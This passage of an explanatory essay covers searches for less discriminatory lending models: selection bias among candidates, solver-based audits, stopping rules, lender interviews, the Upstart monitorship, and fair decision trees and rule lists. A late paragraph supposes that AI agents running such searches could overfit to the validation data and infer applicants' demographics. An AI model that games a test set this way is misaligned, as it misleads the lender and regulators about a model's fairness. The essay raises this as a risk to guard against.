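The lender needs the final check because the model that looks fairest among many is usually less fair than it looks. Suppose a lender trains 100 models that all approve 80% of group A and 70% of group B, so the true gap is 10 points for each. If it tests each model on 1,000 validation applicants from each group, the measured gap will typically be about 1.9 points above or below the true one. The lender keeps the model with the smallest measured gap, which will average 5.2 points if the errors are independent. It will then believe it has almost halved the gap, although the true gap is still 10 points.

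| Models compared | True gap | Average measured gap of the chosen model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 10.0 points |
| 10 | 10 points | 7.0 points |
| 100 | 10 points | 5.2 points |
| 1,000 | 10 points | 3.8 points |

The false gain is smaller in practice, because the lender measures all the models on the same applicants and the models agree about most of them. If the models share three quarters of their error variance, the false gain from 100 models falls from 4.8 points to 2.4. A search also finds real improvements when the models' true gaps differ. If the true gaps varied as much as the independent measurement errors, the best-looking of 100 models would have a measured gap of about 3.2 points and a true gap of about 6.6, so half of the apparent improvement would be real.

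Fresh test data give an unbiased estimate because the lender did not use them to choose the model. This works only once. If the lender dislikes the result and tests another candidate, the test data become a second set of validation data.

### Searching every linear model at once

Training candidate models one by one cannot prove that no fairer model exists. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a method that can prove this, within limits, by searching all linear models, which approve an applicant when a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold.

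The method uses an integer programming solver, software that finds the best solution to problems containing yes-or-no variables. One such variable for each applicant records whether the model makes a mistake about that person. The solver looks for the model weights that minimise the gap between groups in the share of creditworthy applicants refused. The new model may not refuse a larger share of all creditworthy applicants than the lender's current model, or approve a larger share of all defaulters. These conditions are stricter than requiring equal accuracy, which would let a model replace cheap mistakes with expensive ones.

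The solver divides the possible solutions into branches and drops a branch once it proves that nothing there beats the best model found so far. It reports that model and a lower bound on the gap any linear model could achieve on the same records. If the model's gap equals the bound, that model is the least discriminatory one available. If the solver finds no acceptable model, or only a trivial improvement, the lender has evidence that its own model's gap is hard to avoid. Gillis and colleagues call this "refutation".

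The researchers ran 18 audits on three public datasets, covering home equity credit lines (from the scoring company FICO), German loans and census incomes. The baseline models were logistic regressions and random forests. The audits also simulated a stricter lending policy and a population with fewer people who repay. Within a one-hour limit per audit, the solver found a less discriminatory linear model in all 18 and proved it optimal in 14. For the random forests, the researchers let both error rates rise by up to half a percentage point, since a linear model might not match a forest exactly.

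The table gives the results for logistic regression under ordinary conditions. The groups are men and women, except in the FICO data, where they are people with thin credit files and people with fuller ones. Lenders use a thin file as a stand-in for a protected attribute in internal audits.

| Data | Gap on the search data, before and after | Gap on new data, before and after | Defaulters approved on new data, before and after |
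|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 13.9% → 3.3% | 10.2% → 2.3% | 11.6% → 12.6% |
| German loans | 12.3% → 0.0% | 6.9% → 4.7% | 34.4% → 62.3% |
| Census income | 0.9% → 0.0% | 4.7% → 4.3% | 1.2% → 1.1% |

(In the census data, a "defaulter" is someone whose income is below the threshold.)

The FICO result is impressive because most of the improvement held up on new data. The German result is a clear case of the selection trap. With only about 200 people and 56 inputs, the solver found a model that refused none of the creditworthy applicants among them. On new data, it refused 21% of creditworthy applicants and approved nearly twice as many defaulters as the original model.

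Gillis and colleagues report that the gains carried over to new data in 15 of the 18 audits, but they counted only the gap between groups. In all 12 FICO and German audits, the fairer model approved a larger share of defaulters than the original on new data, by 1 to 41 percentage points, so it would fail the business test it had passed on the search data. Some of the fall in the gap may also come from approving more people, which can shrink almost any gap. Gillis and colleagues advise lenders to treat such a model as a reason to revisit their own, not as a finished replacement.

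### How far a gap can fall

However many models a lender trains, the difference in repayment rates between groups limits how accurate a model with equal approval rates can be. In the earlier example, with 100 applicants in each group, even a perfect predictor would leave a nine-point gap in approval rates. Each mistake can close the gap by at most one point, by refusing a creditworthy applicant from A or approving a future defaulter from B. Equal approval rates therefore require at least nine mistakes among the 200 applicants, so a model that achieves them can be at most 95.5% accurate. In general, for two groups of equal size, a model with equal approval rates must have an error rate of at least half the difference in their repayment rates.

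More generally, Black and colleagues argue that a model with few errors and a large gap has little room for improvement, but they expect most models in lending, hiring and housing to have plenty of errors to redistribute. The bank in the example makes 55 errors, far more than nine.

The inputs set a tighter limit. That bank knows only whether each applicant's risk is 10% or 40%, so any fixed rule must approve everybody, nobody, only the low-risk applicants or only the high-risk ones. The only profitable rule is to approve just the low-risk applicants, which leaves a gap of 30 points. Training more models on that score would not produce a better rule. The bank would need another input that separates the people at 40% who will repay from those who won't, so a search that varies the inputs can achieve more than one that only changes the random seed.

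The solver's lower bound is the strictest limit, but it applies only to linear models and the audited records. A decision tree, a new input or a different definition of default might still do better.

### When to stop searching

Critics of a legal duty to search for less discriminatory models worry that the search has no natural end, since the next model might always be fairer. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, treat this as an optimal stopping problem, in which a developer pays for each new model and must decide when another is no longer worth training. Suppose each new model costs a lender $100, and the lender values a one-point cut in the approval gap at $1,000. Another model is worth training only if the lender expects it to cut the gap by more than 0.1 points.

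That expected cut is the chance that the next model beats the best one so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. The lender knows neither number, so Hays and colleagues set a ceiling on each. The improvement cannot be larger than the current gap. After *t* models, with *t* at least 2, the chance of finding a better one is at most

1 − [ (*t* − 1)/*δ* + 1 ]^(−1/(*t* − 1)),

where *δ* is the risk the lender accepts that this ceiling will fail at some point in the search. The table uses a *δ* of 5% and assumes that the best model so far has a gap of 10 points.

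| Models trained | Ceiling on the chance of a better model | Ceiling on the expected cut |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 4.4 points |
| 100 | 7.4% | 0.74 points |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.10 points |

The lender can stop after just under 1,000 models. It can then show a court or its own compliance team a certificate that, with at least 95% probability, the expected gain from one more model is below the lender's threshold. Checking after every model does not weaken this guarantee, as it would with an ordinary statistical test.

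The ceilings are conservative. In this example, the lender would spend nearly $100,000 on training, even though closing the entire gap would be worth only $10,000 to it. Hays and colleagues aim for a guarantee about the next model rather than the best overall value from the search, so the method suits models that are very cheap to train.

The guarantee also assumes that the lender draws every model independently from the same randomised training procedure, so the lender cannot use early results to decide what to try next. Every candidate must meet the accuracy requirement, which the lender can ensure by discarding those that don't. The guarantee covers only the procedure used, so if the lender changed only the seed, it doesn't show whether different inputs could produce a less discriminatory model.

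With limited data, the method also needs an assumption about the selection trap, that the amount by which the chosen model looks fairer than it is does not shrink, on average, as the search continues. The paper states this correctly in words, but its formula reverses the inequality. The researchers also use that expression to check the assumption in their experiments, so the check is less reassuring than it seems.

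They tested the method on census incomes, employment in Alabama and mortgage applications in New York, comparing white people with everyone else. Only the mortgage data concern a lending decision. They trained about four million small models on samples of 3,000 records. For a given model type and dataset, the approval gap often differed by about 20 percentage points between the most and least discriminatory models, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. After about 60 models, each further one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a point on average, and in several cases fewer than ten models were enough. With the stopping rule, they usually trained tens of models more than necessary, and more than that on the mortgage data.

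The ceiling was supposed to fail in at most 5% of searches. It never failed for the three standard types of model on the mortgage data, but it failed in 38% of searches for random forests on the employment data. Hays and colleagues attribute this to the artificial way they simulated the searches and expect the assumption to hold in real use, but they have not shown this. They also warn that real lenders train on hundreds of thousands or millions of records, which should make models more alike and reduce the gains from retraining.

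### What lenders do in practice

Most lenders' searches are much simpler. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about fair lending work in the United States. They contacted more than 100 people, partly through their own networks, and spoke to each participant for up to an hour. They interviewed nobody from smaller institutions or state regulators, and people in sensitive jobs may have described their employers favourably. The interviews took place before the CFPB removed the disparate impact test from its regulation.

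Most participants described "drop-one" analysis as their main method. The lender removes one input, retrains the model, measures the gap and the accuracy, then puts the input back and repeats with the next. A model with 50 inputs yields 50 alternatives. The method misses inputs that work together. If two inputs carry the same information about race, removing either one changes little because the other remains. Several participants said drop-one no longer works for complex models.

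A few lenders went much further, training thousands of candidates with different design choices and keeping the fairest one that performed within 1% or 2% of the original model. One engineer's firm set a budget for the search and trained as many alternatives as the budget allowed, which is a crude version of the stopping rule that lacks its guarantee.

Lenders nearly always set the tolerance for lost accuracy case by case, after the teams responsible for model performance and for fair lending had argued over it. Some allowed no loss at all, and one participant described modellers who insisted that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. Other participants called this inconsistent, because the same lenders let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% as conditions changed before they rebuilt it. A lender that accepts such a decline for convenience has a weak case for refusing a smaller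 one to reduce discrimination.

Participants said regulators' routine examinations drove most of this work, much more than the threat of private lawsuits. Some firms searched mainly to have something to show an examiner. The federal policy change therefore removes the main incentive for many lenders, and the practices in the study may already be declining.

### The dispute over Upstart's accuracy

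The most detailed public record of a lender's search for less discriminatory models concerns Upstart, an online lender that uses machine learning and data about borrowers' education. In 2020 a consumer group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, raised concerns that Upstart charged graduates of historically Black colleges more. Upstart agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let an independent monitor, the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax, test its model. In a letter that year, the CFPB also required Upstart to research approaches that might produce less discriminatory models.

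Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes a search for less discriminatory models. The monitor looked for alternatives whenever a group's adverse impact ratio was below 0.90, a stricter threshold than the usual 0.8. The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. The monitor used optimisation software to explore combinations of inputs, adjusted the model's settings, and measured the performance and disparities of each result. It repeated the measurements on many random resamples of the data to check that improvements were not due to chance. It rejected alternatives that helped one group but created a significant new disparity for another. The monitor found an alternative that would probably have been viable, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished.

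The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records that Upstart adopted nearly all the recommendations but rejected the monitor's standard for how much accuracy an alternative model could lose. The monitor estimated the range in which the original model was likely to perform and accepted any alternative that performed within it. Upstart compared the two models directly and estimated the uncertainty in the difference between them.

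The two methods can disagree. Suppose the original model's measured AUC is 0.700, with a plausible range of 0.690 to 0.710, and the alternative's is 0.695. The monitor accepts the alternative because its AUC falls inside that range. But comparing the models directly is more precise, because they make many of the same mistakes about the same borrowers. The direct comparison might put the loss in AUC between 0.003 and 0.007, and Upstart would then reject the alternative as less accurate.

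Upstart's method is the better way to tell whether one model is less accurate than another. The monitor replies, correctly, that a real loss in accuracy can be too small to matter, since almost any difference becomes detectable with enough data. But the range of the original model's performance doesn't measure what matters to the business either. If the range reflects sampling error, it narrows as the lender tests on more data, so a lender with little data would have to accept a larger loss than one with a lot.

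A better standard would express the loss of accuracy in money and compare it with losses the lender already tolerates. The monitor suggests part of this when it reports that some institutions apply the same limit to a fairer alternative as to the ordinary decline in a model's performance over time. One such limit is a 5% drop in KS, which measures how well the scores separate repayers from defaulters. Upstart answers that its investors are unusually sensitive to accuracy and that its business depends on the most accurate predictions possible.

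The case also qualifies the claim that a model can usually be made fairer without losing accuracy. In the monitor's experience, less discriminatory alternatives often score slightly worse, because the developers have optimised the original for the measure used in the comparison. If a lender accepts only alternatives with equal scores, it may rarely or never adopt one, however thoroughly it searches. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* is right that many models perform almost equally well, but whether a lender benefits from them depends on how large a difference in score it will accept.

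The monitor found no evidence that any single input acted as a close proxy for race, sex or age, but it did not test whether the model combined inputs into a proxy. It found some differences in interest rates for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but all were too small to count under its standard. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024) summarises this as a finding of no pricing disparities.

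### Whether a search gives guidance

A lender that records the choices behind each model it trains can compare the results and see which choices helped. Mukhopadhyay's main objection to searching was that a lender learns that a model fails but not how to repair it. This is true of a lender that trains 40,000 models and looks only at the winner. In the mortgage tests by Hays and colleagues, logistic regression produced an average gap of 30.0 points with 73.4% accuracy, and gradient boosting produced 19.4 points with 78.0% accuracy. A lender with records would know that changing the type of model improved both. Retraining the boosted model with different random choices typically moved the gap by only 1.3 points, so the lender would also know not to spend much time retraining it that way.

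The interviews suggest that guidance is missing partly because of how banks organise the work. At some banks, the people who build the models may not see the results of the discrimination tests, and without those results a search cannot guide their work. One engineer described colleagues who had to change a model without knowing what was wrong with it.

The objection remains strong when the candidate models differ only by chance. A lender can justify choosing one random seed over another because the resulting model has a smaller gap. But if one model approves an applicant and the other refuses them, the lender can offer no better explanation than the seed, since both models are about equally accurate. Screening the inputs at least gives a reason for including each one, though models trained on the screened inputs can still differ by chance.

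Mukhopadhyay also worried about wasting computing power on a search for a model that might not exist. This is largely no longer a concern for small models, because they are so cheap to train. Hays and colleagues estimate that their four million models cost about $165 to train, or $0.00004 each, so 40,000 would cost less than $2. Training on millions of records costs far more, but stopping rules limit the expense, and the solver can sometimes show that no better linear model exists.

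Cheaper computing lets a lender train more models, but the more it trains, the more the winner's measured gap tends to understate its true gap. In the example with identical models, going from 100 candidates to 1,000 lowered the winner's measured gap by another 1.4 points without making the chosen model any fairer. As training gets cheaper, fresh data about applicants whose group the lender knows becomes the scarce resource. A lender that trains ten times as many models should enlarge its validation and test data too.

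AI agents that write code and run experiments could go further than blind search. An agent could read the results so far, form a hypothesis about why the gap is wide, such as two inputs that together reveal race, and design the next model to test it. Looking for the cause of the gap in this way would answer much of the objection about repair. None of the studies above tested such a search, and the guarantee from Hays and colleagues would not cover it, because they assume that earlier results do not influence later models.

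An agent that sees the gap after every run could also tailor its models to the people in the validation data, even if nobody intends it. One bank in the interviews already limits how often its modellers may check an automatic bias estimate, because with about 150 runs they could infer demographic information. A lender that uses agents would need a similar limit, and someone other than the agent should hold the test data until the search is over.

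## Putting fairness and simplicity into the training problem

The searches in the previous section train each model for accuracy alone and measure its fairness afterwards. A lender can instead include accuracy, fairness and simplicity in one training problem. The algorithm then returns the most accurate model of a given size whose gap between groups stays within a set limit. For small models, a computer can prove that no other model of that size that meets the limit is more accurate on the lender's data.

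### The formula

For a decision tree *T*, the usual form is

minimise error(*T*) + *λ* × leaves(*T*)

subject to |approval rate of A − approval rate of B| ≤ *δ*.

The error is the share of applicants the tree misjudges. Leaves are the tree's end points, where it approves or refuses, and *λ* is the penalty for each leaf. If *λ* is half a percentage point, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it corrects more than 0.5% of the decisions. The cap, *δ*, is the largest gap the lender will accept.

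In an invented example, 200 people apply for small, risky loans, 100 from each of two groups. The lender knows whether each applicant has missed a payment and whether their credit history is long or short.

| Missed a payment | Credit history | Group A | Group B | Would repay | Would default | Effect of approval on the gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Long | 55 | 27 | 71 | 11 | +28 points |
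| No | Short | 15 | 31 | 22 | 24 | −16 points |
| Yes | Long | 17 | 20 | 12 | 25 | −3 points |
| Yes | Short | 13 | 22 | 9 | 26 | −9 points |

A tree of depth two classifies each applicant with at most two questions. Here it can make a separate decision for each of the four rows, so there are 16 possible rules. The error counts every mistake equally, which suits a lender that loses as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan.

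Without a cap, the best tree approves only people with no missed payments and a long history. It makes 54 mistakes, an error of 27%, and its three leaves add half a point each, for a score of 28.5. A smaller tree with one question approves everyone with no missed payments. It makes 56 mistakes and scores 29. If each leaf added more than one point, the smaller tree would have the better score.

| Cap on the gap | The best tree approves | Leaves | Mistakes | Actual gap | Adverse impact ratio |
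|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 points or more | No missed payments and a long history | 3 | 54 | 28 | 0.49 |
| 12 to 27 | No missed payments | 2 | 56 | 12 | 0.83 |
| 9 to 11 | Everybody except people with missed payments and a short history | 3 | 69 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 3 to 8 | Everybody except people with missed payments and a long history | 3 | 73 | 3 | 0.96 |
| Below 3 | Everybody | 1 | 86 | 0 | 1.00 |

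The first improvement in fairness adds only two mistakes and raises the ratio from 0.49 to 0.83. Cutting the gap by another three points adds 13 more. At a cap of 3 to 8 points, the best tree has a perverse rule. Among people who have missed payments, it refuses those with long histories and approves those with short ones, only because more members of group B have short histories. Anyone who reads the tree will notice this, and the lender can add a constraint that a longer history may never count against an applicant. With that constraint, the best tree for any cap below nine points approves everybody.

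Training uses the group column only to calculate the gap, and the finished tree does not split on it. Whether the law allows even this use in training is a separate question.

Some methods replace the cap with a penalty, adding *ρ* × gap to the score. The two are not equivalent. In the example, a cap of ten points selects the tree with a nine-point gap, but no value of *ρ* does. That tree beats the one with a 12-point gap only if *ρ* is above 2.33, and the one with a three-point gap only if *ρ* is below 0.33.

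### Integer programming

*Learning Optimal and Fair Decision Trees for Non-Discriminative Decision-Making* (Aghaei, Azizi and Vayanos, 2019) formulates tree building as a mixed-integer program, the type of problem that Gillis and colleagues solved for linear models. Some variables record which input each branching point tests, and others record which leaf each person reaches. Linear constraints connect them, so that if a branching point tests for missed payments, a person who has missed one cannot end up on the side for people who haven't. As with linear models, the solver has proved that its best tree is optimal once that tree's objective value equals the lower bound.

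Aghaei and colleagues penalized unfairness, which they measured by comparing decisions on people who were similar apart from their protected attributes. They tested the method on the Taiwan credit data, census incomes and COMPAS, with 1,000 to 5,000 records in each run. Among models with almost no measured discrimination, their trees were more accurate than a fair version of logistic regression and slightly more accurate than an older method for fair trees. But the solver took between 4.4 and 5.1 hours on average, compared with less than 20 seconds for the fair regression. The time limit was five hours, so many runs evidently ended without a proof that the tree was optimal.

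*Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2022) replaces the penalty with a hard cap and uses a more efficient formulation called FairOCT. The program treats each person as one unit that flows from the top of the tree to a decision, and it maximises the number of people who reach the right decision. The cap can limit differences between groups in approval rates, in one or both error rates, or in approval rates among people who share a legitimate characteristic, such as the number of past offences.

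Trees of depth two took an average of 50 minutes on COMPAS and 1.8 hours on data from 1,000 German loan applicants. On census income data they took 2.3 hours, even though the researchers trained on only 2,700 of the 30,162 records. At depth three, nearly every run hit the three-hour limit.

On test data, the best complex models were on average 4.2 percentage points more accurate than these trees at the same gap between groups. Jo and colleagues call this difference the price of interpretability. On the German data, a random forest beat the depth-two trees by about six points. The forest had nearly 18,000 nodes, while a full tree of depth two has seven.

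The 4.2-point figure has two weaknesses. It covers only the gaps that both kinds of model reached, and the complex models rarely got below five points, while the capped trees often did. Part of the 4.2 points may also be due to the solver, which usually ran out of time before finishing the depth-three trees.

### Dynamic programming

Dynamic programming is a faster method. The first question in a tree splits the applicants into two groups, and the minimum number of mistakes in one group does not depend on the other. An algorithm can therefore solve each group as a smaller problem, add the results, and repeat this for every possible first question.

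With a fairness cap, the two sides of a split can't be solved independently, because a gap on one side can cancel a gap on the other. Suppose the tree in the example first splits on missed payments and the cap is five points. Among people who have missed payments, refusing everyone makes the fewest mistakes, 21. But the best tree that meets the cap approves those with short histories. This makes 38 mistakes on that side, but it offsets group A's lead on the other. An algorithm that kept only the best answer for each side would miss this tree.

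*Fair and Optimal Decision Trees* (van der Linden, de Weerdt and Demirović, 2022) solves this by keeping a list of answers for each side and discarding an answer only when it provably cannot help. In the example, decisions about people who have missed payments can move the gap by between −12 and 0 points. If the tree approves only the long histories among people with no missed payments, group A leads by 28 points, so the final gap must be at least 16. That is over the cap, so the algorithm can drop that answer. It can also drop the answer that approves only the short histories, which leaves group A at least 16 points behind. The two remaining answers are to approve both kinds of history or neither. Combined with the four answers for the other side, they make eight trees to check, and the best one within the cap makes 73 mistakes. Since the algorithm has checked or ruled out every combination,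 this proves that none within the cap makes fewer mistakes.

The researchers compared their method with FairOCT on 12 public datasets, with a cap of one point and a one-hour time limit. The table shows five of the datasets.

| Data | People | Inputs | FairOCT, depth 2 | Dynamic programming, depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 69 | Over 1 hour | Under 1 second | 2 seconds | 12 minutes |
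| COMPAS | 6,172 | 9 | Over 1 hour | Under 1 second | Under 1 second | 9 seconds |
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | 46 | Over 1 hour | Under 1 second | 2 seconds | Over 1 hour |
| Census income | 45,222 | 17 | Over 1 hour | Under 1 second | Under 1 second | 17 minutes |
| Larger census file | 284,556 | 117 | Out of memory | Under 1 second | 32 seconds | Over 1 hour |

FairOCT finished depth two on only four of the 12. The faster algorithm is quick enough to return every tree that no other tree beats on both accuracy and fairness, like the five in the example, so a lender no longer has to choose a cap in advance. On COMPAS at depth two, it found all 29 such trees in about an eighth of a second.

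The number of inputs matters far more than the number of people. *Supplementary Material for Fair and Optimal Decision Trees* (van der Linden et al.) gives an upper limit of *F*^(2^*d* − 1) × 2^(2^*d*) on the number of trees of depth *d* with *F* inputs. For the 69 inputs of the German data, the limit is about 5 million trees at depth two, 2 × 10¹⁵ at depth three and 3 × 10³² at depth four.

Van der Linden, de Weerdt and Demirović (2023), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Optimal Decision Trees using Dynamic Programming*, later proved exactly which goals and constraints such a method can handle. Their general tool, STreeD, handles both fairness constraints and different costs for different mistakes, which a lender needs.

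The methods above need yes-or-no inputs, so someone must first turn a number such as income into questions such as "above $30,000?", and a poor choice of thresholds limits every tree. Newer algorithms work on the numbers directly, and the one in van der Linden's dissertation, *Optimal Decision Trees* (2026), is 10 to 100 times faster than earlier ones that did so. He also reports that optimal trees are clearly better than conventionally grown trees when both size and accuracy count, and that his experiments contradict the common belief that optimal trees overfit more.

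### Fair rule lists

A rule list is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits a person decides the outcome. In *Learning Fair Rule Lists*, Aïvodji, Ferry and colleagues (2019) adapted an existing algorithm to find accurate lists while keeping unfairness below a set limit. Their algorithm, FairCORELS, minimises the error plus a penalty for each rule.

The algorithm builds lists one rule at a time. Later rules cannot undo the mistakes of earlier ones, so those mistakes plus the penalty for length set a minimum score for every list that starts with the same rules. If that minimum is above the score of the best acceptable list so far, the algorithm skips all of those lists. FairCORELS has no such minimum for the gap between groups, because later rules can widen or narrow it, so the algorithm checks each list's gap against the cap. Aïvodji and colleagues stopped each search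 at four million partial lists, so not every result is proven optimal.

Their printed examples show how much performance a model loses under a cap. The last column gives the gap on the capped measure. For equalized odds and equal reliability, it gives the sum of two gaps.

| Data | Capped measure | Accuracy, uncapped and capped | Gap, uncapped and capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Equal rates of "high income" predictions | 82.9% → 80.1% | 9.1 → 1.9 points |
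| Census income | Equal opportunity | 82.9% → 82.3% | 1.3 → 0.8 points |
| COMPAS | Equalized odds | 68.1% → 59.1% | 21.7 → 4.8 points |
| COMPAS | Both predictions equally reliable for each group | 68.1% → 64.5% | 4.6 → 0.9 points |

The 59.1% accuracy is only about four points better than predicting that nobody will reoffend. The list behind it has three short rules, so its flaws are easy to see. It predicts no new offence for anybody aged 26 to 45 without a juvenile record, even a 30-year-old with ten adult offences, but it counts a 50-year-old with two past offences and no juvenile record as a risk. Similarly, the capped income list predicts a low income for people who work more than 50 hours a week in the private sector, probably because most of them are men. Such rules satisfy the fairness formula exactly. They would be just as likely in a model with hundreds of trees and much harder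 to spot, which is a good reason to combine fairness caps with readable models.

### Listing every good tree

Solving one optimisation problem gives one tree, which may have a flaw that nobody thought to forbid. Some algorithms therefore list every small tree whose score is close to the best, so that a person can choose among them. Researchers call this list the Rashomon set. In the example, the best score is 28.5, so a tolerance of 5% admits scores up to 29.9. Two rules qualify, one with an adverse impact ratio of 0.49 and the other with a ratio of 0.83.

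TreeFARMS, the algorithm in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022), was the first to guarantee a complete list for decision trees. In the paper's comparison, four methods that train trees on random samples of the data mostly produced duplicates or trees outside the set. However, with ten inputs and a depth of four, a set may contain more than a trillion trees. TreeFARMS produces them in no particular order, so a user who sets the tolerance too high may wait for hours and get nothing usable.

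*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) solves this by listing the trees from best to worst. For a given first question, the best tree combines the best subtree for each side, and the next best replaces one of them with its runner-up. In the example, ignoring the penalty for leaves, the best subtrees make 33 + 21 = 54 mistakes. The runners-up make 35 and 34, so the next tree makes 35 + 21 = 56 mistakes and the one after that makes 33 + 34 = 67. Because the trees are listed in order, a user who stops early still has the best ones.

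In tests on 30 datasets, this method was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS. In most cases it listed up to a million trees in under ten seconds, even at depth five. Arslan and colleagues also listed the ten million most accurate trees on fairness benchmarks and measured each tree's gap in equal opportunity. On FICO credit data, they removed one input at a time and measured how much the whole list of good trees got worse. Removing an external risk estimate had the largest effect. A lender could use this test on a suspected proxy, and would have little reason to keep the input if good trees remained without it.

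These lists combine the constructive approach with search. Every candidate is readable, and the list is complete, so the lender can say that it considered all the trees within its tolerance. But the lists are sorted by accuracy, so they are best at finding fairness improvements that lose little accuracy. In the example, a lender that needs a gap below five points must accept 73 mistakes, and on real data millions of trees could come before such a tree. Training with a hard cap on the gap finds it directly. The selection trap is also severe with ten million candidates.

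### Penalties in larger models

No exact method can handle a model with hundreds of trees, so builders add a fairness term to ordinary training and accept a good answer without proof that it is the best one. In gradient boosting, this term can be a penalty such as a constant times the squared difference between the groups' average predicted risk. If group B's average is higher, the penalty lowers the target for everyone in group B and raises it for everyone in group A, and the next tree fits these targets using the unprotected inputs. The tree may do so by giving proxies less weight, but it may also lower the predicted risk for people with some trait merely because that trait is common in group B, as the perverse tree did with short credit histories.

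Alekh Agarwal and co-authors designed a method that works with most types of model. It retrains the model repeatedly, changing how heavily it penalizes mistakes in each group, until the gap between groups is small enough. In the experiments by Jo and colleagues, trying 100 settings of these penalties took between 8 and 83 seconds. The results were erratic on COMPAS, which had four racial groups, because the number of settings needed grows exponentially with the number of groups.

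Pangia, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Alternative and Interpretable XGBoost Framework for Binary Classification*, designed a boosted model for lending that a person can read. Each tree asks only one question, so the model is a sum of separate effects, like a scorecard. Together, the questions about one input, such as income, divide it into bands with a number of points for each. The method then merges neighbouring bands so as to preserve information about default and lose information about the protected group. The measure for both is "information value", which for default is

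IV = Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ) × ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the share of defaulters in band *i* and *q*ᵢ the share of repayers. For the group, the same formula compares the protected group with the reference group.

Suppose 40% of defaulters have low incomes, 40% middle and 20% high, while the shares for repayers are 30%, 30% and 40%. Income's information value for default is then 0.20, which the credit industry considers moderate. If the shares are 50%, 20% and 30% for group B and 20%, 40% and 40% for group A, income's information value for group membership is 0.44, which counts as strong. Merging the low and middle bands leaves the value for default at 0.20 and cuts the value for group membership to 0.04. The value for default doesn't fall because people in the two merged bands default at the same rate. Usually a merger lowers both values, and an integer program chooses the best compromise.

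Pangia and colleagues can also require that a higher income never raises the predicted risk, which rules out perverse effects like those above. They report that their model often did better than traditional fair lending models on simulated credit applications and on COMPAS, but it still needs a test on real loans. The merging also treats each input separately, so it can miss proxies that arise from combinations of inputs.

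Adversarial debiasing trains two models against each other. One predicts whether an applicant will default, and the other, the adversary, predicts the applicant's protected attributes from the first model's output. The first model gets a better score when its predictions are accurate and when the adversary's are wrong.

*The Power of Adversarial Debiasing*, an undated article by the online lender Upstart, explains why the company adopted this method. Removing inputs had reduced accuracy without making the model much fairer, and tuning the model's settings had helped slightly but was slow and expensive. Upstart now trains its main model for accuracy alone. A separate model then adjusts the finished predictions as little as possible while keeping the adversary from detecting protected attributes. The company says this improves fairness significantly with minimal loss of accuracy, but it publishes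 no figures. The size of the loss matters because Upstart earlier rejected its outside monitor's standard for how much loss is acceptable.

Upstart acknowledges that the method assumes predictions are unbiased if the adversary cannot detect the attribute. Whether this holds depends on how good the adversary is. Suppose everyone in group A has a predicted risk of 15%, while half of group B has 5% and half has 25%. Both groups average 15%, so an adversary that only applies a single weight to the score cannot tell them apart. A cutoff of 20% would still approve all of group A and half of group B. Upstart also argues that a separate adjuster makes the process easier to interpret. That is true for its own staff, who can see how much each prediction changed, but the reasons given to a refused applicant must also reflect the effect of this second model.

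### Choices the formula leaves open

The lender must still choose which gap to cap, and that choice can determine whether the model has to change. The uncapped income list had a gap of 9.1 points in its rate of "high income" predictions but only 1.3 points in equal opportunity, so a two-point cap on equal opportunity would have left the list unchanged.

The lender must also choose what counts as a mistake. If a default in the worked example cost four times as much as a repaid loan earned, only the tree with the 28-point gap would make money. Under any tighter cap, the best tree would refuse everybody, which is equal but useless. Accuracy is also a poor goal when one outcome is rare, because the best tree can be little different from giving everybody the more common label. Van der Linden, de Weerdt and Demirović left two datasets out of their comparison because this was true of the best tree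 of depth three.

A cap that holds in training may not hold for new applicants, because the selection trap also affects solvers. If a lender trains on 500 people from each group and approves about three quarters, chance alone typically moves the measured gap by about 2.7 points, so the sample is too small to measure the gap precisely enough for a one-point cap. One of the 12 datasets above has only 118 people, so a single decision in the smaller group moves the gap by at least 1.7 points. Jo and colleagues' test results show that low gaps can carry over to new people, but a lender should still set the training cap below its real limit and check the result on fresh data.

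Speed is still a constraint for lenders with many inputs. Screening the inputs first, as Mukhopadhyay proposes, would help. Cutting the German data from 69 inputs to ten would reduce the maximum number of depth-three trees from about 2 × 10¹⁵ to 2.6 billion. The proof would then cover only trees built from those ten inputs, so a fairer tree that used a discarded input could still exist.

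## Readable models or complex models with explanations

A lender that requires a readable model may lose some accuracy, but Rudin argues that the loss is usually negligible and that high-stakes decisions need models a person can read in full. She calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for data with meaningful columns, such as credit records. In 2018 she wrote that she had never come across a high-stakes problem that required a black box, meaning a model too complicated or too secret for people to follow.

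Many online lenders, and the companies that sell them software, take the opposite view. They train the most accurate model they can, usually boosted trees, then test its approvals for disparities and explain each refusal afterwards. Some of the best evidence for this approach comes from *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), a study by the Stanford researchers Blattner and Spiess with the nonprofit FinRegLab. Blattner and Spiess treat transparency as a means of writing honest refusal notices, checking for discrimination and managing risk, and a lender may not have to read the whole model to do these things.

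### The FICO challenge

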